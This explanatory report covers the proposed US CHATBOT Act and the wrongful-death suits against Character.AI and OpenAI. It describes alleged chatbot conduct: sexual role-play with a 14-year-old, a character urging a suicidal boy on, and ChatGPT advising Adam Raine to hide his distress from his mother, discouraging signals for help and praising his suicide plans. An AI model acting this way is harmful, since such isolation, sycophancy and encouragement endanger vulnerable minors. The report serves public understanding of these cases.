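# Chatbot harm lawsuits and the child mental-health case for the CHATBOT Act

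## What is the CHATBOT Act, and why was it introduced?

The CHATBOT Act (in full, the Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act) is a US Senate bill that would give parents control over how people under 18 use AI chatbots. These are programs that hold open-ended conversations and generate their replies instead of following a script. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example. A companion chatbot is designed or marketed to act as a friend, partner or fictional character, like the personas on Character.AI. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the bill as S. 4407 on 28 April 2026. His co-sponsors were Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, John Curtis, a Republican from Utah, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California. By then, several families were suing chatbot companies over their children's suicides.

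As introduced, U.S. Congress' *CHATBOT Act* (2026) would require a chatbot company to put any user it knows to be a child (under 13) in a family account, through which a parent controls the settings and can read the conversations. A teen (13 to 17) could have an ordinary account, but only with verifiable parental consent, which the company would have to obtain by a method reasonably designed to show that the person consenting is the parent. If the parent did not want a family account, the company would lock the teen's settings at their most protective level. Companies could not use children's or teens' personal data to target advertising at them. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce the Act. Families would gain no right of their own to sue, as the CQ-Roll Call reporter Mollenkamp noted in *Family accounts would be mandated for kids in chatbots bill*.

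### What counts as a chatbot

The bill covers only programs that accept a user's input, carry on an interactive conversation and produce unscripted replies. It excludes programs with a narrow purpose, such as customer service or technical assistance, and programs that only teach. A bank's customer-service chatbot is therefore exempt, but ChatGPT is covered even when a child uses it for algebra, because it isn't limited to that use. The bill's duties apply only to websites, services and apps whose "primary function" is to provide a chatbot.

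Other bills define chatbots differently. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *Chatbot Definitional Approaches*, compared state and federal bills for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. They found that proposals in Vermont, Arizona and Massachusetts cover any automated system that simulates conversation, which may include old customer-service tools with fixed menus of answers. Bills in Utah and Nebraska cover only chatbots that give human-like responses, that minors are likely to use and that have at least a million monthly users. Bills in Iowa and Missouri define chatbots by how they work, covering programs that take open-ended input and produce content their developer did not determine beforehand. S. 4407 came two months after the comparison and takes much the same approach.

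There is less agreement on what makes a chatbot a companion. Under California's SB 243, a program qualifies if it can simulate a social relationship, however the company markets it. New York's S-3008C defines companions by their behaviour, such as remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The GUARD Act, a rival federal bill from Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, defines them by intent. In the introduced wording, reproduced by the legislation site Bill Sponsor, an "AI companion" gives adaptive, human-like responses and is designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic talk. OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general assistant, so a test of intent might exclude it, while a test of capability could include it if it can sustain something like a friendship.

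As introduced, the CHATBOT Act from Cruz and his co-sponsors has no separate definition of a companion chatbot. Its account rules would apply to ChatGPT and Character.AI alike, and it mentions companionship only as a subject for a study.

### The sponsors' reasons

The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff Introduce New Bill Giving Parents Control*, includes statements from all four senators. They gave rather different reasons for supporting the bill.

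Cruz said the rapid development of chatbots has "left many parents in the dark" and that Congress can "put parents back in control." He named no specific injury, and added that with the right safeguards, AI can help a child's education without endangering the child's well-being.

Schatz cited "reports of AI chatbots encouraging kids to hurt themselves" and said that for some children chatbots are "replacing real life relationships" and isolating them from family and friends. These claims need different evidence. Anyone with the chat log can check whether a chatbot encouraged self-harm in a given conversation, but finding out whether it displaced a child's friendships requires evidence from months of that child's life. A lonely child may have turned to the chatbot because they already lacked friends.

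Curtis said that parents deserve "clarity and control" and that the bill would "limit manipulative design" so that parents, not algorithms, "hold the reins." He did not say which designs he meant, but they may include the rewards, notifications and targeted advertising that, according to the committee's text, certain companies have used to keep adolescents engaged for longer. In June, Curtis and Schiff introduced a separate bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, in response to concern about children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support and companionship, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

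Schiff named more harms than any other sponsor. He said people in California and across the country had seen the "tragic consequences" of chatbots that, "in the worst cases," encouraged self-harm, emotional dependency, violence and exploitation. Emotional dependency here means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company so much that it causes distress or crowds out other support. Schiff was the only sponsor to mention violence or exploitation. He also called the bill a "first step," a more modest description than Cruz's.

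Broadly, the two Republicans spoke about control and the two Democrats about injury. Their press statements are only a few sentences each, so they are limited evidence, but the difference shows up elsewhere too. In its April announcement, the committee, which Cruz chairs, described the risks as inappropriate content, inappropriate language and addictive features. Self-harm appeared only in the quotations from Schatz and Schiff. The release from Senator Brian Schatz's office, *Schatz, Cruz Introduce New Bill To Protect Kids On AI Chatbot Platforms*, opens with almost the same sentence as the committee's and adds a promise of "higher safety safeguards for young users." The committee later changed its wording. Members sent the bill to the full Senate with unanimous support at the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session 24* (2026) on 5 August, and the committee's announcement, *Cruz, Schatz's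 CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*, listed "pro-suicide messaging" among the risks.

### The factual claims behind the bill

The Senate Commerce Committee's one-page summary, *CHATBOT Act*, is the fullest statement of the sponsors' factual case. It contains eight claims about minors and chatbots that can be checked against evidence.

| Claim | The committee's wording | Evidence that would bear on it |
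|---|---|---|
| Most teens use chatbots | "A majority of American teenagers" report using them, as do "a large percentage of children" | Surveys of minors and their parents |
| Chatbots have encouraged self-harm | "Reports have alleged" that some have | Chat logs; tests in which researchers pose as minors |
| Chatbots have fostered emotional dependency | "Reports have alleged" that some have | Studies that follow the same users over time |
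| Chatbots have exposed minors to sexually explicit content | "Reports have alleged" that some have | Chat logs; tests on accounts registered to minors |
| Chatbots weaken memory recall | "Research notes" that they "may" | Experiments that compare recall with and without a chatbot |
| Chatbots weaken the ability to tell human from non-human relationships | "Research notes" that they "may" | Studies of how children of different ages understand chatbots |
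| The dangers grow in long conversations | They "can grow more acute during prolonged interactions" | Tests of the same chatbot early and late in a conversation |
| Product features prolong use | "rewards, nudges, and notifications that can keep children hooked" | Inspection of the products; companies' usage data |

The committee cited no survey, study or lawsuit for any of these claims. It stated flatly that most teens use chatbots and that some companies use rewards and notifications. It hedged nearly everything else, including its claim that companies "may even" exploit minors' data for targeted advertising and encourage them to spend money inside the product. The two developmental claims are the vaguest. The phrase "research notes" doesn't show how many studies the committee had in mind, whether they involved children, or whether they dealt with chatbots or an older technology.

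The committee wrote that prolonged conversations raise the risk of "chatbot drift," which appears to mean what this report calls long-conversation drift, the weakening of a chatbot's safety behaviour as a conversation gets longer. The bill would therefore let parents limit how long a minor can use a chatbot and how many past messages the chatbot can draw on before the company must delete them from the chatbot's working memory. Parents have no guidance on what limits to choose. The bill would leave that question to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing body, which would have to analyse how many messages or how much time it takes before a chatbot departs from its intended behaviour.

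The bill also calls for a study, which suggests that the sponsors did not regard chatbots' effects on mental health and social development as settled. It would direct the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research, to study how using chatbots for companionship affects minors' mental health and real-world social lives. The study would also cover "sycophantic or excessively affirming behavior," meaning a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter users, even when they are wrong or at risk. (The introduced text gives the foundation two years to carry out the study but only one year to report the findings, presumably a drafting slip.) Proposing controls and a study together is consistent, because letting a parent switch off notifications requires much less proof of harm than banning a product would.

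### Where the lawsuits come in

The committee did not mention any lawsuits in its April announcement or its summary. The senators did not say whether "reports" meant news stories, researchers' tests or court filings.

Journalists mentioned the lawsuits alongside the bill. On the day the bill was introduced, the Reuters story *U.S. lawmakers take on AI chatbots, fraud in new bills* (Godoy, 2026) described the family accounts, quoted Cruz, and reported that OpenAI "faces several lawsuits" alleging that it violated product liability laws, which can make a seller liable for harm from a defective product. Godoy wrote that the plaintiffs include parents who allege that ChatGPT "coached" their teenage son in self-harm before his suicide. The description fits *Raine v. OpenAI*, the case over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine. OpenAI contends that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than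 100 times, according to *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*, by the lawyer Nhando (2026). Godoy did not write that the suits had prompted the bill, and mentioned no defendant other than OpenAI.

Other reporters that week gave different context. Mollenkamp pointed to recent testimony in Congress from parents whose children had died by suicide after online interactions, including with chatbots, and to the GUARD Act, which another Senate committee was about to consider. Committee staff told Axios (*Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*) that the bill drew on recent hearings and on input from parents' advocates. They also wanted a law that courts would not strike down under the First Amendment. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Introduces Bills Targeting Kids' AI Safety and Literacy* (2026) repeated the senators' reference to reports but did not mention the lawsuits.

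Three weeks later, on 21 May, Nhando made a stronger claim, describing the CHATBOT Act and the GUARD Act as bills "introduced in response" to a wave of lawsuits. The argument for this is that the bills' provisions match the allegations. For instance, parents in the cases allegedly had no way to see what their children were doing, and the CHATBOT Act would let them read the logs. The match is suggestive, but the same provisions would make sense to a senator who hadn't read any of the complaints. Nhando also writes that individuals could sue under the CHATBOT Act, but the introduced text contains no such right.

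Still, the hearings and lawsuits overlap as explanations, because some of the same people took part in both. Megan Garcia told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in September 2025 that she was the first person in the United States to bring a wrongful death suit against an AI company over a child's suicide. (In a wrongful death suit, surviving relatives argue that the defendant is legally at fault for a death.) Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified at the same hearing. If this was among the hearings Cruz's staff had in mind, the plaintiffs influenced the bill as witnesses, whether or not anyone on the committee had studied their court papers.

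### How a civil suit proceeds

Much of what the public knows about these cases comes from legal complaints, which plaintiffs write before any judge or jury has weighed the evidence. Families have sued in federal courts and in California's state courts, and the stages of a lawsuit are similar in each.

A suit begins when the plaintiff, the party suing, files a complaint. According to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, a guide for the public, the complaint describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it, shows that the court has authority over the case and asks for relief, such as money or an order that the defendant stop doing something. A complaint establishes only what the plaintiff alleges. It may quote genuine chat logs, but the plaintiff's lawyers choose the excerpts and the defendant has not yet answered.

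The defendant can then file a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case at once. A U.S. Courts guide for journalists lists the usual grounds, including that the court lacks jurisdiction or that the law recognises no such claim. When considering the second of these, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's well-pleaded facts are true, "even if doubtful," but only for that ruling, according to a teaching outline from Lewis & Clark Law School. California's state courts have an equivalent called a demurrer. The California Courts self-help page *Motions and cross-complaints* explains that a defendant can use it to argue that the plaintiff should lose even if everything the plaintiff says is true. Guidance from the California Court of Appeal for people appealing such a dismissal notes that the trial court has not yet established the facts.

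When a judge allows a suit over a chatbot to go ahead, the company could be liable if the family proves its account. A judge may instead dismiss the suit because the law recognises no such claim, which means the family's account would not be enough even if it were true. Either way, the judge has not decided what the chatbot wrote or whether it contributed to a death.

If the case survives, it moves to discovery, in which the two sides exchange documents and lawyers question witnesses under oath. In a chatbot case, the family might obtain the company's internal safety tests, and the company might obtain the teen's full message history. Discovery can turn up the best evidence in the dispute, but it produces no findings, and the public may see little of it. Journalists have no right to attend the questioning, and the exchanged evidence does not automatically enter the trial record. Afterwards,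 either side can ask for summary judgment, in which the judge decides some or all of the case without a trial because no factual dispute requires one and the law clearly favours one side.

U.S. Courts reports that the "overwhelming majority" of civil cases end before trial, either by a judge's order or by settlement. In a settlement, the parties agree on terms that often stay secret. Garcia agreed in January 2026 to settle her suit against Google and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. A settlement does not establish who was at fault. A company may pay because it expects to lose or because a trial would cost more, and outsiders usually cannot tell which.

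At trial, a jury hears the evidence, or a judge does if both sides give up their right to a jury. The plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely true than not. This standard, called "preponderance of the evidence," is much lower than the proof beyond a reasonable doubt required in criminal cases. A jury that finds for the plaintiff then sets the damages. The verdict concerns one plaintiff's injury, so a jury could find a company responsible for a particular teen's death without hearing how often chatbots harm the other teens who use them.

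## What happened in the lawsuits against Character.AI?

Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the first families' lawsuits, before any jury heard them. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October, and on 2 December *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named a buyer for the company's chatbot platform. The families' allegations against the company remain unproven.

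### How Character.AI worked

Character Technologies launched Character.AI as a website in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared, and later released a phone app. Users could chat with characters made by the company or by other users, and many of the characters were based on famous people or fictional figures. Characters were easy to make, according to the *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) that Megan Garcia's lawyers filed after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. A user typed in a name, tagline, short description and greeting, and could add a longer "definition", usually a sample of dialogue. The user then chose whether to make the character public, share it by link or keep it private.

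The company's language model used this text to generate all of the character's messages after the greeting, which was in the creator's own words. The creator could see how many people had talked to the character, but not what it had written to them. Garcia's lawyers emphasized the model's role because Section 230, a 1996 law, shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others. They argued that if the company's own model wrote the messages, the company had supplied the content. They also alleged that a character could turn sexual even when its creator had instructed it not to.

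The chats looked like text messages between people. Three dots appeared as if a character were typing, and replies included hesitations such as "Uhm". Many characters allegedly insisted they were real when users asked. Character.AI did display a notice above its chats that everything the characters said was made up.

Teenagers could use the app for free. According to Garcia's lawyers, Apple's App Store rated it for ages 12 and over until about July 2024, when the rating rose to 17 and over. They alleged that before then the company had no real barrier to children using the app.

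### Why the families also sued Google

Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on chatbots at Google and left in November 2021 after it declined to release their work to the public. Garcia alleges that Google thought the technology too risky to launch under its own name but encouraged it anyway, then gave the start-up money, staff and technology, which made Google in effect a co-creator of the product. Her complaint also cites two business deals. Character.AI began a partnership with Google's cloud-computing business in May 2023, and in August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the start-up's models and rehire both founders.

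Garcia's son started using the app a month before the cloud partnership and died about five months before the larger deal, which complicates her argument. To hold Google liable for his death, she would have needed evidence that it helped create the product before those deals. Her lawyers alleged this "upon information and belief", a phrase for claims a plaintiff believes but cannot yet confirm. Google said that the two companies were separate and that it had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's models.

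Families also had a practical reason to sue Google. Character.AI was losing money, so a family that won a large verdict against Character Technologies alone might have struggled to collect it. Garcia's lawyers estimated that Character.AI spent $30 million a month on operations and had about 139,000 subscribers paying $9.99 a month, which comes to roughly $1.4 million a month.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

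Garcia sued in federal court in Orlando, Florida, on 22 October 2024. Sewell had begun using Character.AI on 14 April 2023, two weeks after his 14th birthday, and died by suicide on 28 February 2024. Garcia's lawyers alleged that he became dependent on the app. By early summer 2023, he had withdrawn to his bedroom and quit his school basketball team. He was repeatedly late for school because he could not wake up. When his parents took away his phone, he looked for old devices to keep chatting on.

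His parents found him a therapist, who saw him five times in November and December 2023 and diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and advised less time on social media.

Most of Sewell's conversations were with characters from *Game of Thrones*, including Daenerys Targaryen. Several characters allegedly engaged in sexual role-play with him, though he had mentioned his age in chats. The Daenerys character told him she loved him and wanted to be with him. Sewell wrote in his journal that he was grateful for "not being lonely" and for his experiences with Daenerys. When he told the character he was thinking of suicide, it allegedly kept returning to the subject. It asked whether he had a plan and, when he expressed doubts, replied that they were no reason not to go through with it.

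In late February Sewell got into trouble at school, and his parents took his phone until the end of the school year. On the night of his death he messaged the Daenerys character that he was coming home to her, as the public radio station WUSF (2024) reported, and the character urged him to come. Because Sewell had discussed suicide with the same character, his message could be read as a sign of danger rather than as part of a fantasy romance. Part of the dispute was whether the company should have designed its product to detect that danger and interrupt the role-play.

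Garcia sued for wrongful death. Under strict product liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, she alleged that the product's design was defective and that the company failed to warn children and parents of its dangers. She also alleged negligence, deceptive trade practices under Florida law and intentional infliction of emotional distress. She sought money and a court order requiring changes to the product.

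Character.AI said it was heartbroken by Sewell's death and announced new safety measures, including a pop-up that would direct users to a suicide prevention line when they typed certain phrases. It also disputed part of the evidence. Users could edit a character's replies, and Jerry Ruoti, the company's head of trust and safety, said its investigation had found that Sewell rewrote some of them to make them explicit. He said the most sexually graphic responses came from the user.

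Garcia's lawyers had already acknowledged that some messages in Sewell's account were labeled "edited" and that they could not tell whether the originals were more or less harmful. The company's records could have shown which words the model had generated. Even if Ruoti was right about the most graphic lines, his statement did not cover the replies about suicide, and the company had still let a 14-year-old carry on a sexual role-play.

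Causation would have been harder to prove than the content of the chats. Sewell's decline followed his first use of the app, as his mother's lawyers stressed, but mood disorders often begin in adolescence, and a boy may turn to a chatbot because he is already unhappy. He was also sleeping badly, in trouble at school and had recently lost access to his phone. The lawyers treated most of these problems as effects of his dependence on Character.AI. That is plausible, particularly given how far he allegedly went to stay connected, but the sequence of events alone is not enough to establish it.

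The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, but in May 2025 she let most of it go ahead. She said she was not ready to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she ruled that Garcia could bring product liability claims over the app's design. In its entry *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*, Tech Policy Press' online tracker of technology lawsuits lists the outcome as a denial of the motion. The ruling left the factual disputes over Sewell's death for later.

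### The later family cases

The second family to sue lived in Texas. A.F. (2025), in *Testimony of A.F*, told senators that she had filed a product liability suit in late 2024 over harm to her son, who has autism. Her complaint, which concerned self-harm and violence, included a screenshot in which a character, after the boy complained about limits on his screen time, expressed sympathy with children who kill their parents. Because the boy survived, his family could not sue for wrongful death, but they challenged many of the same design choices as Garcia.

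Three more families, two in Colorado and one in New York, sued in mid-September 2025 over a suicide, a suicide attempt and sexual content. Their cases brought the number of known suits over harm to minors from the company's chatbots to six, according to the legal newsletter Mealey's in *Character Technologies Facing 3 More Suits Over Chatbots' Harm To Minors* (2025). The lawyers also used harsher language than before. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) quotes them accusing the programmers of designing a product that would "abuse and molest children" and then marketing it as safe for them.

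One of the Colorado suits, *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, concerned Cynthia Montoya's 13-year-old daughter, Juliana, who died by suicide in November 2023, three months before Sewell. Her parents alleged that some characters sent her sexual messages, as Garcia had alleged of the characters Sewell talked to. But their case centred on Juliana's relationship with a character called Hero, in whom she confided as a friend. She allegedly told Hero many times that she was thinking of suicide. Hero answered with sympathy and encouraged her to keep talking to it, but did not direct her to a crisis service or alert anyone who could help.

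Garcia alleged that a chatbot had pressed Sewell, who was suicidal, to kill himself, while Montoya complained mainly that the chatbot Hero had done nothing more than comfort Juliana when she was suicidal. A filter for sexual or pro-suicide messages might have stopped some of what Sewell allegedly received, but it could have missed many of Hero's replies, which read like a kind friend's. To protect Juliana, the company would have needed a system that recognised repeated statements of suicidal intent and responded, for example by ending the role-play or contacting a parent.

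Montoya's case would probably have been harder to win on causation, because she could not rely mainly on the harm in Hero's words. She would have had to persuade a jury that a referral or a warning would have changed what Juliana did, or that Hero had drawn Juliana away from people who would have noticed. Character.AI expressed sympathy to the family and said it cared about users' safety. Google again denied any part in designing the product.

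### The January 2026 settlements

On 6 January 2026 the parties to a Texas suit asked the court to pause it because they had reached a settlement that would probably resolve similar cases too, according to Mealey's *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026). News of a wider deal came the next day. Character Technologies and Google had agreed to settle suits over injuries to several minors, including the suicides of two teenagers, according to Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Wisner Baum, a law firm that advertises for clients with injury claims, counts five settled suits in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York, including Garcia's and Montoya's.

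Fortune (2026) reported that the filings described a "settlement in principle" without details and contained no admission of liability. The public does not know how much money the families received. Google's participation in the settlement does not show that it helped to build Character.AI.

The settlements also left the claims about causation untested in court. No court decided which of the explicit lines in Sewell's chats the model had written, or whether he would have lived if the Daenerys character had answered differently. No court heard experts on whether Juliana's talks with Hero worsened her distress or only recorded it. A judge in a later case can't treat the payments as proof on any of these questions, and the other families' lawyers must present their own evidence.

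Other families also sued. *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (Levine, 2026) reported in June that new suits were still being filed and that no court had found a defendant liable in the remaining cases. Kentucky had become the first state to bring a chatbot harm case when it sued Character.AI the day after news of the settlement broke.

### From age limits to bankruptcy

By then, Character.AI had stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, a change it made in late 2025. According to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, the company described its measures as "extraordinary steps" that were more conservative than those of its peers. The restriction went further than the CHATBOT Act would, because the bill would let a parent approve a teen's use. The restriction also removed the product at issue in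 the lawsuits from any minor whose age the company correctly identified.

The lawsuits seem to have contributed to the decision, though regulators were also putting pressure on the company. One commentator quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* thought other companies might follow, in response to government investigations and the public outcry the lawsuits had caused. In 2026 Character.AI began monitoring conversations more closely and offering more help to users who mentioned self-harm.

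On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed in Delaware for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its business. The company's chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

*Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that legal costs contributed to the company's bankruptcy, but that the company said in court papers its business would have been unsustainable even without them. Garcia's lawyers had predicted something similar two years earlier. They wrote that the financing Google provided in the 2024 deal would cover about 18 months, after which nothing of lasting value would be left, though the company lasted somewhat longer.

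### The fight over the chats

In November, a bipartisan group of 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, opposed the bankrupt company's plan to sell its users' conversations with the platform. The sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered as minors', according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Some users had told characters posing as therapists or doctors about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The buyer would also receive the "risk scores" the company had assigned to flagged users, Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*.

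The states based their legal argument partly on the company's privacy policy, which included the sentence "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." They also objected that the proposed terms would not bind the buyer to that policy. The buyer would not have to honour users' requests to delete their data either, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026), a release from Oregon's Department of Justice. At the states' urging, the bankruptcy court ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent reviewer, to examine the sale.

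Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was incorporated on 13 November. The next day, Character Technologies chose it to make the opening offer of $10 million for the consumer app and user data. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge approved that role only on condition that the bidder reveal who was behind it. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

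Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims the company owned, with a $20 million bid. In its announcement, Character.AI denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said that the platform would keep running, that adult users would keep their chat histories, and that no accounts of under-18 users, or their associated data, would go to the buyer. As of 5 December, the sale still needed the bankruptcy court's approval. The judge had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sale around the end of the month.

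Excluding minors' accounts addresses the states' most emotionally charged objection, but it may not exclude everything children wrote. A teenager who registered with a false birth date could count as an adult, as could someone who used the app at 15 in November 2023 and has since turned 18. The announcement does not explain how the company will treat chats these users wrote as minors.

### What bankruptcy means for people with claims

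A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. Families who have not settled, whether or not they have sued, must generally submit their claims to the bankruptcy court by a deadline. A federal district court can still hold a trial over an injury or death, but a family that wins gets a share of whatever money remains. Lenders with collateral and the lawyers and advisers running the bankruptcy are usually paid first. Most injury claimants are paid alongside ordinary unsecured creditors, who split the rest in proportion to what the company owes them.

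There may be little money to divide among creditors. The two winning bids include about $45 million in cash, while Character Technologies had more than $50 million in debt when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Insurance might cover some injury claims. A family that settled in January would also be a creditor for any settlement money Character Technologies still owed it at the time of the filing.

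Families can't expect the new owner to pay either. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI sought to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. If the judge agrees, Smirks and Pangs would generally not be responsible for injuries that happened before the sale, and claimants would seek payment from the sale money instead. The new owner could still face suits over harm its chatbots cause later.

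Google is therefore the most promising source of money for a family with an unsettled claim. The automatic pause ordinarily protects only the bankrupt company, so suits against Google and the founders can usually continue. But these families would have to prove that Google shared responsibility for the product. That was among the weaker parts of Garcia's complaint, and it was never tested because the cases settled.

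They will also need the chat logs. The logs from minors' accounts are to stay with a company that will soon have no platform and little money. The attorneys general want children's conversations protected from misuse, and deleting the logs would be the surest way to do that. But if a parent has not yet sued, deletion could destroy the best evidence of what a chatbot wrote to their child.

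## What do the lawsuits against OpenAI allege?

Ten months after Megan Garcia sued over Character.AI, a California couple brought the first suit of this kind against OpenAI, over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam Raine. Adam first used ChatGPT, a general assistant, for help with homework rather than for companionship, but his parents allege that within months it had become his closest confidant. Other families and users have since sued, most of them over harm to adults.

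### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, after their son Adam died by suicide on 11 April. The *Raine v. OpenAI complaint* (2025) alleges that ChatGPT's part in his death would have stayed hidden if the family had not searched his devices.

Adam started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024. He asked it about geometry, chemistry, Spanish verbs and university admissions, and in October about California's rules for teenage drivers. By January 2025 he was paying for a monthly subscription.

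Late that autumn he began to write about his feelings. He asked why he felt lonely, anxious and bored but not sad, and mentioned that his grandmother and his dog had recently died. ChatGPT replied with an explanation of emotional numbness and an offer to talk more. When he wrote that he saw life as meaningless, it replied with a question about what still mattered to him. He answered that he loved his family and lived for them. The lawyers treat these exchanges as the start of his dependence, because ChatGPT kept him talking and did not suggest seeing a professional. Individually, though, the replies are mild, and a thoughtful friend might have written something similar. The case relies much more on what came later.

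In December, Adam wrote that he found it calming to know he could end his life if something went terribly wrong. ChatGPT answered that many people with anxiety take comfort in such thoughts. The lawyers allege that from January it gave him detailed information about suicide methods, sometimes adding crisis resources. Between 22 March and 4 April, he told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts and sent photographs of injuries from two of them. ChatGPT offered sympathy and some first-aid advice, and sometimes suggested medical care, but it continued the conversation each time.

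Some of the most serious allegations concern what ChatGPT told Adam about his family. Adam once wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother. ChatGPT replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", while it had seen everything and was still his friend. After the second attempt, Adam tried to get his mother to notice an injury, but she did not comment on it. ChatGPT called this proof that the person who should be paying attention could not see his pain, and added, "You're not invisible to me." Three days later, Adam described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health, and ChatGPT told him it was "honestly wise" to avoid the subject with her for now.

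A few minutes later, he wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to. This is probably the most damaging exchange in the complaint, because Adam was in effect proposing to ask for help and ChatGPT allegedly talked him out of it. In the same passage, ChatGPT offered to help him work out who in his life might be "safest" to tell, but it also offered to keep the matter "just here, just us."

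ChatGPT also allegedly encouraged his plans. In April it praised one of them as if it were a piece of writing. When Adam worried that his parents would blame themselves, it replied that he did not owe them his survival and offered to help him write them a letter. On his last night, according to the lawyers, it coached him on taking alcohol from his parents' cabinet without waking them, then answered technical questions about his preparations. When he told it what they were for, it replied, "I know what you're asking, and I won't look away from it."

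### What OpenAI's systems allegedly detected

OpenAI has moderation software, separate from the chatbot, that scores messages and images for categories such as violence and self-harm. The Raines' lawyers allege that the software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. By March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, often past two in the morning. ChatGPT's memory feature had allegedly stored his age and his description of the chatbot as his "primary lifeline".

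Yet the lawyers wrote that OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation, although ChatGPT would refuse to provide song lyrics on copyright grounds. The last photograph Adam sent, which showed his preparations, scored zero for self-harm risk. If that is accurate, the software failed when it mattered most, and a rule that ended conversations based on its scores might not have been enough.

The lawyers published the figures before discovery and did not explain how they had obtained them. OpenAI lets outside developers use its moderation tool, so the lawyers may have run Adam's messages through it after his death. In that case the scores would show that OpenAI could have detected the danger, but not that its systems did so at the time. The lawyers also stress that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. That total presumably includes references to suicide hotlines,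 so it is a poor measure of how often ChatGPT encouraged him.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but denied responsibility, arguing that a full reading of the chats shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

OpenAI's central factual claim is that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. In a passage of its answer to the lawsuit quoted by Calvert (2026) in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, OpenAI also says ChatGPT refused to answer many of his questions about self-harm.

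The Raines' own complaint partly supports this. Their lawyers quote an exchange in which ChatGPT at first resisted and gave crisis resources, and they acknowledge that it responded to some of Adam's most urgent messages by gently suggesting he seek help. The two sides may therefore agree that ChatGPT made many referrals but disagree about how much these mattered when it went on to answer the question anyway. A hundred referrals would equal a little over a quarter of the 377 flagged messages, although the two sides were counting different things. The number of referrals also doesn't rebut the allegation about Adam's family, because ChatGPT could have given him a hotline number in one message and advised him in another to hide his distress from his mother.

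OpenAI also argues that Adam was at risk long before he used ChatGPT. He told the chatbot that he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts for several years, and the Raines' own complaint quotes him writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. This makes it hard to argue that ChatGPT gave him the idea. The Raines could still argue that it made a vulnerable boy's death more likely. The next section covers whether that is enough in law.

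OpenAI also says that in the days and weeks before his death, Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly asked people he trusted for help and that they had ignored him (Carrier Management, 2025). The company is relying on a distressed teenager's account of the people around him. If the Raines' excerpts are representative, ChatGPT had encouraged him to see his mother's silence as neglect, so the disputed conversations may have partly shaped that account.

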